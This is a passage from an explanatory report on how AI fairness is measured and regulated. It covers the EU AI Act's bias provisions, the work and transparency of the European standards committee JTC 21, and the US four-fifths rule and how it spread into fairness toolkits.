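Civil society groups are present. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. They included representatives of ETUC, the consumer body ANEC, and Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms. Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, also took part.

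Some of these organisations lead groups. ETUC has chaired the inclusiveness group since it began in January 2023, and Small Business Standards runs the working group on risk management. ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for this with grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 a year to ETUC, but the money covers all their standards work, not just AI. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

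Equinet's involvement matters most for fairness because its members decide discrimination complaints, including the Dutch cases about Meta and Breeze. In an explainer for the network, MacLaren argues that equality bodies must help develop the standards because following them will create a presumption of compliance. The Commission counts Equinet among the active participants, but its participation does not show how much its experts have changed a draft.

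The committee as a whole may not have enough expertise in rights. *Standardised bias* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) reports that the Commission, in its draft request of January 2025, told CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and data protection. A 2022 draft contained a similar instruction. Gornet and Maxwell see the same gap in the outside bodies that assess some products, which are accredited for impartiality and technical competence but not for knowledge of rights.

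The Commission defends industry's central role on the grounds that the work needs highly technical people and that companies will be the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to have engineers design a test and check that it can be run at reasonable cost, but much weaker reasons to let their employers decide how large a disparity job applicants should have to accept.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

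Outsiders cannot easily check these claims about influence. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that cooperate in their work. When participants use information that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct also forbids them to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It also asked for rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

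The Commission resisted most of this in its reply of 12 February 2026. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, that an overriding public interest justified disclosing finished harmonised standards, which companies had previously had to buy. The Commission argued that the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft is not yet law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also noted that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

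The Commission also rejected the expert-group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this requirement to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that make AI systems. That objection is reasonable, but it does not apply to the demand to publish experts' employers, which would exclude nobody. On that demand, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

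Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April, which her office published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, and asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies.

Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later under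 the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which sounds more critical than the decision itself. The Commission does not appear to have answered the suggestions publicly by early December.

Disclosing a committee's minutes would help researchers. If a standard recommended one fairness metric, the minutes could show whether the committee had compared it with others and who had argued for it. Without the minutes, a researcher would have to treat the recommendation as settled or infer the reasons for it from the standard's text.

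### Whether a standard would close the argument

Even an open and well-qualified committee could do harm by setting a numerical threshold for unfairness. Gornet and Maxwell argue that such a threshold would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, which the law would not accept, and that no one can set one for every situation. A company that met the threshold could call its system "fair enough" and stop improving it.

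The CE mark could make the result look more final than it is. Providers must put this mark on high-risk systems that comply with the Act, and consumers often misread it as a guarantee of quality. Gornet and Maxwell mention breast implants and glucose monitors that carried the mark despite serious defects. A job applicant who learned that a hiring tool had a CE mark might assume that an official had tested it for discrimination, even though the provider may have done the whole assessment itself.

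*Standardising Equality in the Algorithmic Society* (Xenidis and Fahimi, 2025) concerns a slower effect. Fahimi had led the interviews in which computer scientists asked for standards, and Xenidis had written about keeping equality law flexible. They propose to study how standard-setting under the AI Act will "affect, transform, contest and stabilise" ideas of equality. For example, if every vendor tested hiring tools for equalised odds, engineers and auditors might gradually come to treat equal error rates as the meaning of equality, though no legislator had chosen that definition.

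This is a research agenda, so it has questions but no findings yet. The two scholars now run a working group at CAIS, a German institute for internet research. Its members, who include Weerts, come from law, philosophy and computer science. CAIS's description of the group, *Standardising Justice in the Algorithmic Society*, mentions plans for a joint publication but lists no results beyond the agenda.

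A standard might not close the dispute completely, because judges could still apply discrimination law to a system that met it, and a committee can revise its own text. Leaving the dispute open also has drawbacks, because employers keep using hiring tools while experts argue. The objection is strongest against standards that set thresholds. A standard that only fixed how to measure disparities might improve the debate. Chouldechova could explain the COMPAS dispute partly because she could compute both sides' metrics from the same records.

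### Committees that avoid the choice

So far the committees seem to have avoided imposing a definition of fairness. Gornet found that standards organisations were "playing it safe" by writing documents too general to force a hard choice among values. The standards reminded her of the 436 AI ethics charters she had analysed earlier, because they recycled the charters' principles without turning them into steps a company could follow. The committee's main standard on trustworthiness risked largely repeating the law and the charters.

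Davis and Schmidt noticed that two early European documents on data quality and unwanted bias also avoid saying directly what bias is. They see a dilemma for CEN and CENELEC, because vague standards will not guide anyone, but prescriptive ones will not suit the many kinds of AI system or the different values of the societies that use them.

Gornet last updated the thesis in March 2025, and the drafts may have changed since. If the finding still holds, there is less reason to fear that engineers will impose their own idea of fairness. But a vague harmonised standard would leave researchers no closer to knowing what to aim for, and a provider that followed it could gain the presumption of conformity while choosing whichever metric suits it. The choice would then pass from a committee with doubtful authority to a company with even less, and the company could cite an official standard in its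 defence.

### What happens without a standard

Supporters of standards reply that somebody has to turn the law into practice. Davis and Schmidt, who are otherwise critical, accept that lawmakers cannot supply every detail in a fast-moving field and that standards bodies can draw on more technical expertise. Standards also give companies legal certainty. An article in The European Files, written from the standards bodies' point of view, describes their process as consensus-based and open to academics, industry, smaller firms and representatives of society.

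Having no standard is also unattractive. Each vendor of hiring tools would choose its own metric, comparison groups and test data, and in many cases would then assess its own compliance. It would not have to consult an equality body or a union. JTC 21 has flaws as a forum, but it does include people from such organisations.

Gornet and Maxwell agree with much of this. They think a fairness standard could give companies a common vocabulary, let buyers compare products, and give authorities a uniform way to check them. Vendors might compete on fairness, as they already do on NIST's face recognition tests. But they worry about fairness hacking, because a standard that lists several metrics would lend authority to whichever one a vendor picks. This worry has much less force if the standard makes vendors report every metric.

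### Proposals to repair legitimacy

The most developed proposal that follows from this point came in 2024 from Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, the last two of whom had helped to devise conditional demographic disparity. According to Gornet and Maxwell, they argue that standards bodies should neither answer questions of value themselves nor look for a consensus on them. The bodies should instead write standards for "ethical disclosure by default", which would give users, regulators and judges the information they need to decide whether a system respects fundamental rights in a particular setting.

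Gornet and Maxwell argue that a standard may define the known fairness metrics, explain how to calculate them, and describe how a company should assess risks and who should be responsible. They say it should not specify the metric for a given use, set an acceptable level of unfairness, or fix how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

The provider of a shortlisting tool that satisfies predictive parity, for example, could truthfully advertise that its shortlists are equally reliable for both groups. A disclosure standard that covered all three metrics would also require the provider to report any gaps in shortlisting rates and error rates. An equality body could then ask the employer to justify those gaps.

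A standard that specifies what to measure but leaves others to judge the result is the best answer to the objection about authority. The committee would still make some value choices, because it must decide which groups and metrics to include. The approach also depends on regulators and judges using the figures, and so far they have decided few cases about algorithms. It would give researchers a shared method and comparable results without setting a target.

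Gornet proposes replacing general standards with standards for particular sectors and uses, so that the requirements can fit the technology and its context. A recruitment standard could specify which applicants to count and which records to distrust, and a medical one could start from the true prevalence of a disease. These standards would be less vague, but a more specific requirement is more likely to contain a choice among values. Gornet therefore still opposes thresholds, which leaves sector standards to specify tests and procedures.

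Others would change who makes the decision. Publishing the experts' affiliations and paying for more civil society experts would make the committee easier to trust, though its members would remain unelected. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if harmonised standards are missing or do not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, so it has a better claim to make a contested choice than a private association does. In February 2026 it had no plans to use this power, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

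## Does the EU AI Act say how fairness is to be measured?

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for bias, test the system against metrics and thresholds, and record the results. It does not name a fairness metric or set a required value for one. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still contains no such metric or value.

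Most of these duties do not bind fairness researchers. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university team can therefore study whichever metric it likes. The Act affects researchers mainly through their partners, such as the banks and insurers that worked with the people Fahimi and colleagues interviewed, because those companies may have to comply and may pay for methods that help them do so.

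### What a provider must do

Article 9 requires a company that sells the shortlisting tool to manage risks throughout the tool's life. Under Article 9(2)(a), the company must identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right under the EU Charter, so Meding concludes that the company has to look for discrimination, although this part of the Act doesn't use the word. The Commission's first draft did not mention fundamental rights here. The Council, which represents the member states, added them in 2022.

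The company must then reduce each risk as far as technically feasible, until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes that judgment or how. It also covers only the risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If few women apply because of how an employer advertises a job, the company could argue that the problem lies outside its duty.

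Article 9(8) comes closest to what many fairness researchers want. It requires a company to test its system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, but lets the company choose those metrics and thresholds. The words "prior defined" should make fairness hacking harder, since a company that has fixed its metric in advance cannot test several and report whichever one gave the best result. That protection is limited, because the company could run informal tests before defining the metric, and it could pick a new one for the next version of the system.

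Article 10(2)(f) requires the company to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 10(2)(g) requires it to take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom employers will use the tool. Article 10 gives no figure for what counts as "appropriate" or "sufficiently" representative.

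The rule on feedback loops in Article 15(4) applies only to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Suppose the tool learns from which of the shortlisted applicants employers eventually hire. If employers hire few women, the tool will shortlist fewer women, and will then have fewer examples of women who succeeded. The company must eliminate the risk of this kind of feedback loop or reduce it as far as possible.

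Annex IV lists what the company must put in its technical documentation. Point 2(g) covers the metrics the company used to measure accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts", along with signed and dated test reports. Other points cover the trade-offs the company made, the tool's accuracy for particular groups, and why the performance metrics suit the tool. These requirements resemble the advice of Weerts and colleagues, who wanted developers to justify their choices instead of looking for a number in the law.

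| Provision | Duty on the provider | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(2)(a) | Identify and analyse risks to fundamental rights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Article 9(8) | Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Required, none named | Required, none named |
| Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Examine data for bias and act on it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Article 15(4) | Prevent or reduce biased feedback loops | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
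| Annex IV(2)(g) | Document how it measured discriminatory impacts | Required, none named | Not mentioned |

The documentation is for national authorities and outside assessors, so rejected applicants and researchers will not normally see it. Small and medium-sized companies may supply a simplified version, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms. If the Commission's form for the simplified version does not require the reasons for choosing a metric, many sellers of hiring tools may never write them down.

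Researchers may learn more from the instructions for use, which must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The instructions must also report, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for specific groups. Providers have to submit these instructions to an EU database of high-risk systems, except for systems used in law enforcement and migration. If companies that make hiring tools reported group figures there, researchers could compare products without negotiating access to each one. But a company can decide that group figures aren't appropriate, and two companies that do publish them may use different metrics.

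The Act also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". A fairness benchmark could fit the last category, though this provision would not require anyone to use it.

### Data and decisions

Meding searched the Act for terms such as "bias", "fairness" and "discrimination", and analysed the articles that contained them. The main finding was that the Act mostly regulates the data that go into a system, whereas most fairness research measures the decisions that come out. Demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity all compare decisions, so none of them applies directly to the duty in Article 10. Methods for finding and correcting bias in the data themselves are less developed.

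A company can have good data and still sell a tool that treats groups differently. Suppose it trains the shortlisting tool on accurate records of 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with 500 suited applicants in group a and 200 in group b. An engineer who checked only the data might find no problem, but no useful tool can satisfy all three metrics because the base rates differ.

Developers could adapt an existing metric to the data. If they apply the formula for demographic parity to the recorded outcome Y instead of the tool's decision Ŷ, they get:

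$$P(Y=1 \mid A=a) - P(Y=1 \mid A=b) = 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$$

This gap of 30 percentage points is just the difference in base rates. The records in this example are accurate, but a real company would not know that. The same gap would appear if managers had underrated hundreds of people in group b. The company would need evidence from outside the dataset to tell the two cases apart, so even a metric designed for Article 10 could not show on its own whether the data were biased.

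Meding published this analysis before the 2026 amendment, which kept the wording of these duties on bias and did not define bias. The amendment's main change on this subject was to move the permission to use sensitive personal data for detecting and correcting bias into a new Article 4a, and to extend it to organisations that use high-risk systems and companies behind other AI systems. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), legislators recognised that organisations using a system can cause bias too. But Article 4a only permits these additional organisations to look for bias and does not require them to do so.

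Meding's finding therefore still holds for the articles that mention bias, but providers can't ignore a system's decisions. Article 9 covers risks from using the system, and the tests it requires are of the whole system. A company cannot document "potentially discriminatory impacts" without looking at what the system does to people. The Act covers decisions through its risk management and documentation requirements, but it doesn't limit how unequal they may be.

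Meding also points out that a provider has to work out, before anyone uses the tool, whether a bias in the data is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, even though it may not know how each customer will use the tool. An employer could move the cutoff for a shortlist or apply the tool to a different kind of job, and either change could create a gap between groups that the provider's tests did not find. Fairness tests by the provider alone may therefore be incomplete or fit the wrong setting.

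### The draft standard on bias

JTC 21, the European committee that drafts the standards, is supposed to supply the details that the Act omits. Its draft on bias is prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* ("prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final). If the committee adopted a fairness metric for high-risk systems, most researchers would look for it in this document.

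The German standards body DIN lists an English draft dated November 2026 in its catalogue entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to DIN's summary, the draft covers the assessment and treatment of bias, including bias in any data that developers use to build or test a system and bias that results from the algorithm's design. Covering algorithm design goes further than a strict reading of Article 10, which mentions only data. Meding notes that standards have to stay within the law they support, so the sections on algorithms may have to rest on other articles, such as Article 9.

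In the context of the AI Act, the draft's definition includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. (A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer.) A developer who has written down what the system should do can test for departures from it, even when the system ought to treat groups differently, as one for detecting breast cancer ought to treat women and men. Davis and Schmidt observed that bias is a highly contested idea, "even (or perhaps especially)" in technical fields, and the committee can avoid settling that argument by referring to the companies' own specification.

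However, the definition has a serious weakness as a test for discrimination. Suppose the company that sells the shortlisting tool specifies that it should prefer applicants without career breaks. The tool then shortlists far fewer women, because more women than men have taken time off to care for children. The company got what it specified, so it might not call the result unwanted. Under EU discrimination law, the employer would still have to justify the disadvantage, whatever the company or the employer had wanted. Article 10(2)(f) likewise refers to discrimination that the law prohibits, not to the provider's wishes.

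The phrase "in the context of the AI Act" may be meant to close this gap by requiring companies to treat unlawful bias as unwanted. DIN's summary also says that the draft "includes" unwanted bias, so it could cover other kinds too. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) gave a narrower description earlier, in February 2026, reporting that the document addressed bias "not intended by the AI provider or AI deployer". It is unclear whether the committee then widened the scope or somebody merely reworded the summary.

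Neither description mentions a fairness metric or a threshold. The word "measures" in the title could refer to measurements, steps a company should take, or both. A single compulsory threshold would be hard to combine with a definition of bias that varies from one specification to another. The public descriptions therefore suggest a process in which companies state what they want, assess the system against it and treat the differences, though the standard could still recommend particular metrics.

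Danish experts have stated this approach more openly. Danish Standards, which also runs the secretariat of JTC 21, describes a specification on bias that gives no guidance on what is fair and leaves readers to decide which biases are wanted, unwanted or neutral. The specification is meant to help people make an informed decision that takes account of legislation and their own values. A researcher could use such a document to structure a discussion with a partner company, but the two would still have to agree on a metric.

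A companion draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality of datasets. According to ETUC, it defines metrics for characteristics such as representativeness, completeness and correctness. So the clearest mention of metrics in the public descriptions is for data rather than decisions, as Meding's analysis of the Act would suggest.

### A list of metrics without a choice

An older document shows that standards committees are willing to describe fairness metrics. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) is the European edition of a 2021 international report on bias in AI. Its section on assessing bias and fairness has headings for equalised odds, demographic parity, equality of opportunity and predictive equality, as well as one for other metrics. Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, while equality of opportunity requires only the first and predictive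 equality only the second.

A list like this gives researchers shared names and formulas, which is useful when papers and companies use the same word for different things, but it does not specify which metric to apply. The three versions of the shortlisting tool from the opening example show how much that choice matters. All three shortlist 500 people from group a and find 80% of the suited applicants in both groups, but they shortlist different numbers of people from group b.

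| Shortlisted from group b | Equality of opportunity | Predictive equality | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 320 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 500 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A company that chose equality of opportunity could sell any of the three versions and truthfully report that it had passed a test from an official document. The first version would shortlist two and a half times as many people from group a as from group b. The third would shortlist equal numbers, but 340 of the 500 people from group b would be unsuited to the job.

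Predictive parity, which the first version satisfies, does not have its own heading. The makers of COMPAS essentially relied on that metric, whereas ProPublica complained about false positive rates, which predictive equality compares. This doesn't show that the committee took ProPublica's side, because predictive parity may appear among the other metrics. But even a list that looks neutral can influence which metric developers choose, since a busy developer is more likely to use one that has its own heading.

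The report is also a *technical report*, which gives information and contains no requirements. A company cannot comply with it as it would with a standard, and it does not create a presumption of conformity.

Its list of sources of bias helps in interpreting the newer draft. The list includes unrepresentative samples, labels, missing features, Simpson's paradox, and engineering decisions such as the choice of algorithm. It also includes "requirements bias". If people can introduce bias when they write a system's requirements, a company that measures bias against its own specification may miss the bias that the specification introduced. The preference for applicants without career breaks would be an example.

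### Acceptable risk

The committee's draft on risk management takes a similar approach to thresholds. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) sets out how a provider should identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

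Article 9 leaves open who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the draft gives that decision to the provider. The Act also requires the provider to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, so a provider cannot lawfully set a lenient limit on acceptable risk and do no more than meet it. But two careful providers could still set different limits.

The draft treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition works reasonably well for a machine that might injure its operator, because people mostly agree on what an injury is. It is harder to apply to a gap in shortlisting rates. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the tool shortlists 40% of the men and 32% of the women. At the men's rate, it would have shortlisted eight more women.

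One company might have decided in advance to accept a gap of no more than five percentage points between the groups, in which case its tool fails, because the gap is eight points. Another company with an identical tool might have decided that no more than 1% of all applicants should lose a place because of such a gap. Its tool passes, because eight people are 0.8% of 1,000. Both criteria are objective in that anyone can check them, but the second hides the harm to a small group among a large number of applicants, much as negative dominance did in the early court cases.

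The draft has an annex on fundamental rights, with a section on setting criteria for interference with them. The annex may steer companies away from the second kind of criterion. But it is "informative", which in a standard means it offers guidance and adds no requirements, so a company could comply with the standard without following the annex.

Some flexibility is reasonable, because the same draft has to cover exam monitoring, credit scoring and emergency calls, and a single acceptable level of risk for all of them would make little sense. The committee could have set levels for particular uses, but it would then have had to choose among values, which its critics think it has no authority to do.

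### The timetable

The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023 (Meding gives the date as March) and updated the request in 2025. JTC 21 missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and by early that year it was clear that companies would not have the standards in time.

The standard on quality management, EN 18286, was the furthest advanced. National standards bodies voted on the draft in an enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026, but ETUC reports that it failed to win enough support, both by number of countries and by population, and drew 1,288 comments. The working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with the disputed comments.

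The revised text passed. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists EN 18286:2026 separately from the standards still in development, which include prEN 18228 and prEN 18283. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard itself, sets out how an AI provider should manage quality. That can help a company make sure somebody carries out the fairness tests and keeps the results, but it is not a standard for deciding what the results should be.

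In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the preamble, legislators blamed delays in finishing the standards, issuing guidance and setting up national authorities. The legislators expected the Commission to have the supporting documents ready in time, but the new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished.

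The draft on bias, prEN 18283, is on a tight schedule. The working group reviewed it at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June. The version in DIN's catalogue is dated five months after that. EN 18286 took up to nine months to get from the end of its enquiry to publication. If the enquiry on prEN 18283 ends in early 2027 and publication takes as long, the final standard would appear in autumn 2027, a few weeks or months before the duties begin. The Commission would still have to review and cite it.

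The draft on risk management is somewhat ahead, with a German public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

Developers designing hiring tools for 2028 have to choose their metrics before they know what the final standard on bias will contain. Some may not need the standard for years, because a company that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the new duties apply can keep selling that model without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. A vendor that releases its tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the Act's rules on bias until it redesigns the tool, although its customers would still have to obey discrimination law.

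Because of the delay, the committee has not yet settled the text on bias, so researchers who have found, for example, that a metric is unreliable for small groups can still use the public enquiry to try to get a warning into the standard.

### Impact assessments

The Act requires some users of high-risk systems, including public bodies, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using them. ETUC describes a guide to these assessments that Denmark's national human rights institute and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law published in December 2025. Users of the guide discuss how severe and likely each negative effect is, involve people the system may affect or their representatives, and record their decisions.

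An expert note from May 2026 is more relevant to fairness researchers because it covers impact assessments in EU-funded projects. The note, which is not official EU guidance, uses graded levels of impact instead of numeric scores.

Grades suit the subject better than a numerical score because no accepted formula converts a gap in shortlisting rates into an amount of harm to a fundamental right. A score of 6.4 out of 10 would look more exact than the judgment behind it. But two teams could grade the same eight-point gap differently, so grades do not make results comparable across studies. A research team could use such an assessment earlier, to decide which groups to consult and which disparities to measure, and then choose a metric for each.

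### Which of the four positions the text supports

The Act and the draft standards support the view that the law gives no target value better than they support the other three responses to the hope for guidance. Weerts and colleagues based this view on discrimination law before the EU adopted the Act. The EU has since written a long and technical product law, amended it, and requested standards to fill in the details. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that the choice of fairness metric still rests with providers, standards and the courts' interpretation of discrimination law. Public descriptions of the standards suggest that the committees are passing much of their share of the choice back to the providers.

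R1's hope for "common ground" has only partly come true. Researchers and companies can expect to share some vocabulary, a sequence of steps and a duty to document their metrics, which could make fairness research easier to fund and explain. But a doctoral student will still have to decide whether to optimise for equal shortlisting rates or equal error rates.

Wachter and colleagues' plan to turn legal tests into measurements is compatible with the Act. For a hiring tool, a company could choose conditional demographic disparity as its metric under Article 9(8) and explain in its documentation why the metric is suitable. It would have a good argument, because the metric comes from case law on the discrimination Article 10 refers to. But a competitor could comply just as well by choosing equalised odds.

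For now, scholars who feared vague standards have more to worry about than those who feared that standards bodies would impose a definition of fairness. That could change if the final version of prEN 18283 requires one metric or sets a limit for a particular use, such as recruitment. Until then, the company that sells a system will usually decide what counts as fair enough, subject to review by an authority or a court.

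## What happened when US rules set a number?

American regulators have several times set a figure or formula for comparing groups, which the EU has not done. The best known dates from 1978, and fairness researchers later built it into their software. New York City and Colorado wrote others to cover algorithms. Each rule should be judged separately on whether its number was clear, whether companies followed it and whether it measured discrimination, because a rule can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

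### The four-fifths rule

Suppose an employer's test passes 40% of the men who take it and 30% of the women. The four-fifths rule divides the lower rate by the higher:

$$\frac{30}{40} = 0.75$$

Four-fifths is 0.8, so the test falls short. It would have to pass 32% of the women to reach the line.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued together in 1978. Under the Guidelines, enforcement agencies divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. They "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact, and generally do not regard a higher ratio as such evidence.

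Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that an employer whose test had an adverse impact was expected to validate it, which meant proving by the professional standards of industrial psychology that the test was related to the job. The agencies did not ask for this proof if the test had no adverse impact. Validation was technical and expensive, so employers had a strong reason to stay above 0.8.

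But the agencies called the ratio a "rule of thumb" and did not mean it to settle individual complaints. A smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if there were few applicants. An employer's recruitment drive or reputation for discrimination could also distort the ratio by changing who applied.

Judges have treated the rule with similar caution. The Supreme Court observed in 1988 that the rule had "not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts", and federal appeals courts have declined to make it the legal standard. Judges usually want to know whether a gap could have arisen by chance, which the ratio does not measure. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a court can find disparate impact even when the ratio is above 0.8, and can decline to find it when the ratio is lower. Even after a plaintiff presents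 convincing statistics, the employer can still justify the test.

Nobody seems to have derived the 0.8 figure from a principle. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced it to California's 1972 guidelines and found no official explanation for it. According to a later handbook they found, the drafters compromised between a camp that wanted 70% and one that wanted 90%. The drafters also wanted a proper statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff could not have run one. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had as many as 80,000 investigations a year by 1978 and needed a way to pick the serious ones.

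The rule's arithmetic is very clear, but its legal effect has never been as clear. The 0.8 threshold is a tool for sorting case files, and a developer who reads it as the amount of inequality that American law permits has misunderstood it.

### From rule of thumb to fairness metric

Many computer scientists read it in roughly that way. In 2015 Feldman, Venkatasubramanian and three co-authors published *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, which gave the rule a formal definition. A dataset has "disparate impact" if:

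$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{minority})}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{majority})} \le 0.8$$

Watkins and Chen compared this definition with the Guidelines clause by clause. The Guidelines describe what certain agencies will generally regard as evidence in employment cases, whereas the formula defines disparate impact itself, for any yes-or-no decision. The formula also compares the minority with the majority instead of with the most successful group. If the majority passes a test at 30% and the minority at 40%, the ratio under the formula is 1.33, which does not count as disparate impact. Under the Guidelines the ratio is 0.75, which the agencies would generally regard as evidence of disparate impact.

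Even the choice between "less than" and "less than or equal to" can change the result. The auditor's hiring system shortlisted 40% of men and 32% of women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. It passes under the Guidelines, which flag ratios of *less than* four-fifths, but fails under the formula, which also flags four-fifths itself.

Feldman and colleagues wrote that they used the value 0.8 for "notational convenience only", as Watkins and Chen acknowledge, but others adopted the number without that caveat. Watkins and Chen looked at seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. The documentation for one of them, Audit-AI, called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another, Aequitas, applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics as well, including false positive rates, for which the Guidelines provide no basis. Two of the commercial products had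 customers in finance, although the federal lending regulations do not mention the four-fifths rule.

Watkins and Chen put the toolkits' downloads at more than 600,000, but that figure somewhat overstates the problem because well over half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the only toolkit without a suggested threshold. However, they also found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and borrowed 80% from IBM's toolkit. Apparently, developers who need a number to finish their work will take one wherever they can find it.

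The toolkits also changed how the ratio was used. A regulator calculates it after an employer has chosen people, but a developer can build it into training by setting the algorithm to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. Raghavan and Kim describe a manual version common among makers of hiring tools. Developers test a finished model for gaps between groups, remove the inputs that contribute to any significant gap, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes.

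This may be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination, but it is also a good way to avoid lawsuits, since a plaintiff will struggle to establish a prima facie case against a model that its makers tuned to pass the expected test. Industrial psychologists have long calculated the four-fifths ratio before an employer adopts a test, but they traditionally weighed it against evidence of how well the test predicted performance. When an algorithm enforces the ratio automatically, nobody has a reason to find out why the women were scoring lower.

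Watkins and Chen have no data on whether the toolkits harmed anyone, and they concede that it is hard to prove the 2015 paper caused the threshold to spread. But their evidence is enough to conclude that developers widely applied the threshold, including in fields where it had no legal standing, and that some of them believed they were following the law.

### What the ratio leaves out

The four-fifths rule is demographic parity with a tolerance, so a developer who adopts it has chosen one of the competing fairness metrics, perhaps without noticing. In the opening example, the tool shortlisted 500 of 1,000 applicants from group a. The version that satisfied predictive parity shortlisted 200 from group b, a ratio of 0.40, and the version that satisfied equalised odds shortlisted 320, a ratio of 0.64. Both fall short of the required 0.80. To pass, the tool must shortlist at least 400 people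 from group b, where 200 people are suited to the job.

That may be the right result if the records of who is "suited" are themselves biased, but the ratio cannot show whether they are.

The ratio also doesn't account for the number of applicants. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms of different sizes that each hire 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply, a ratio of 0.67. If the smaller firm had ten applicants of each sex, it hired three men and two women. Had it hired one more woman and one fewer man, the result would have counted as adverse impact against men. If the larger firm had a hundred applicants of each sex, its gap is better evidence of a real difference, but it still misses the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. By a standard test, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten if the firm's process treated both sexes alike.

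When there are very many applicants, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, as Wachter and colleagues warned. Courts therefore tend to consider both the size of a gap and its significance, without applying a fixed formula to either.

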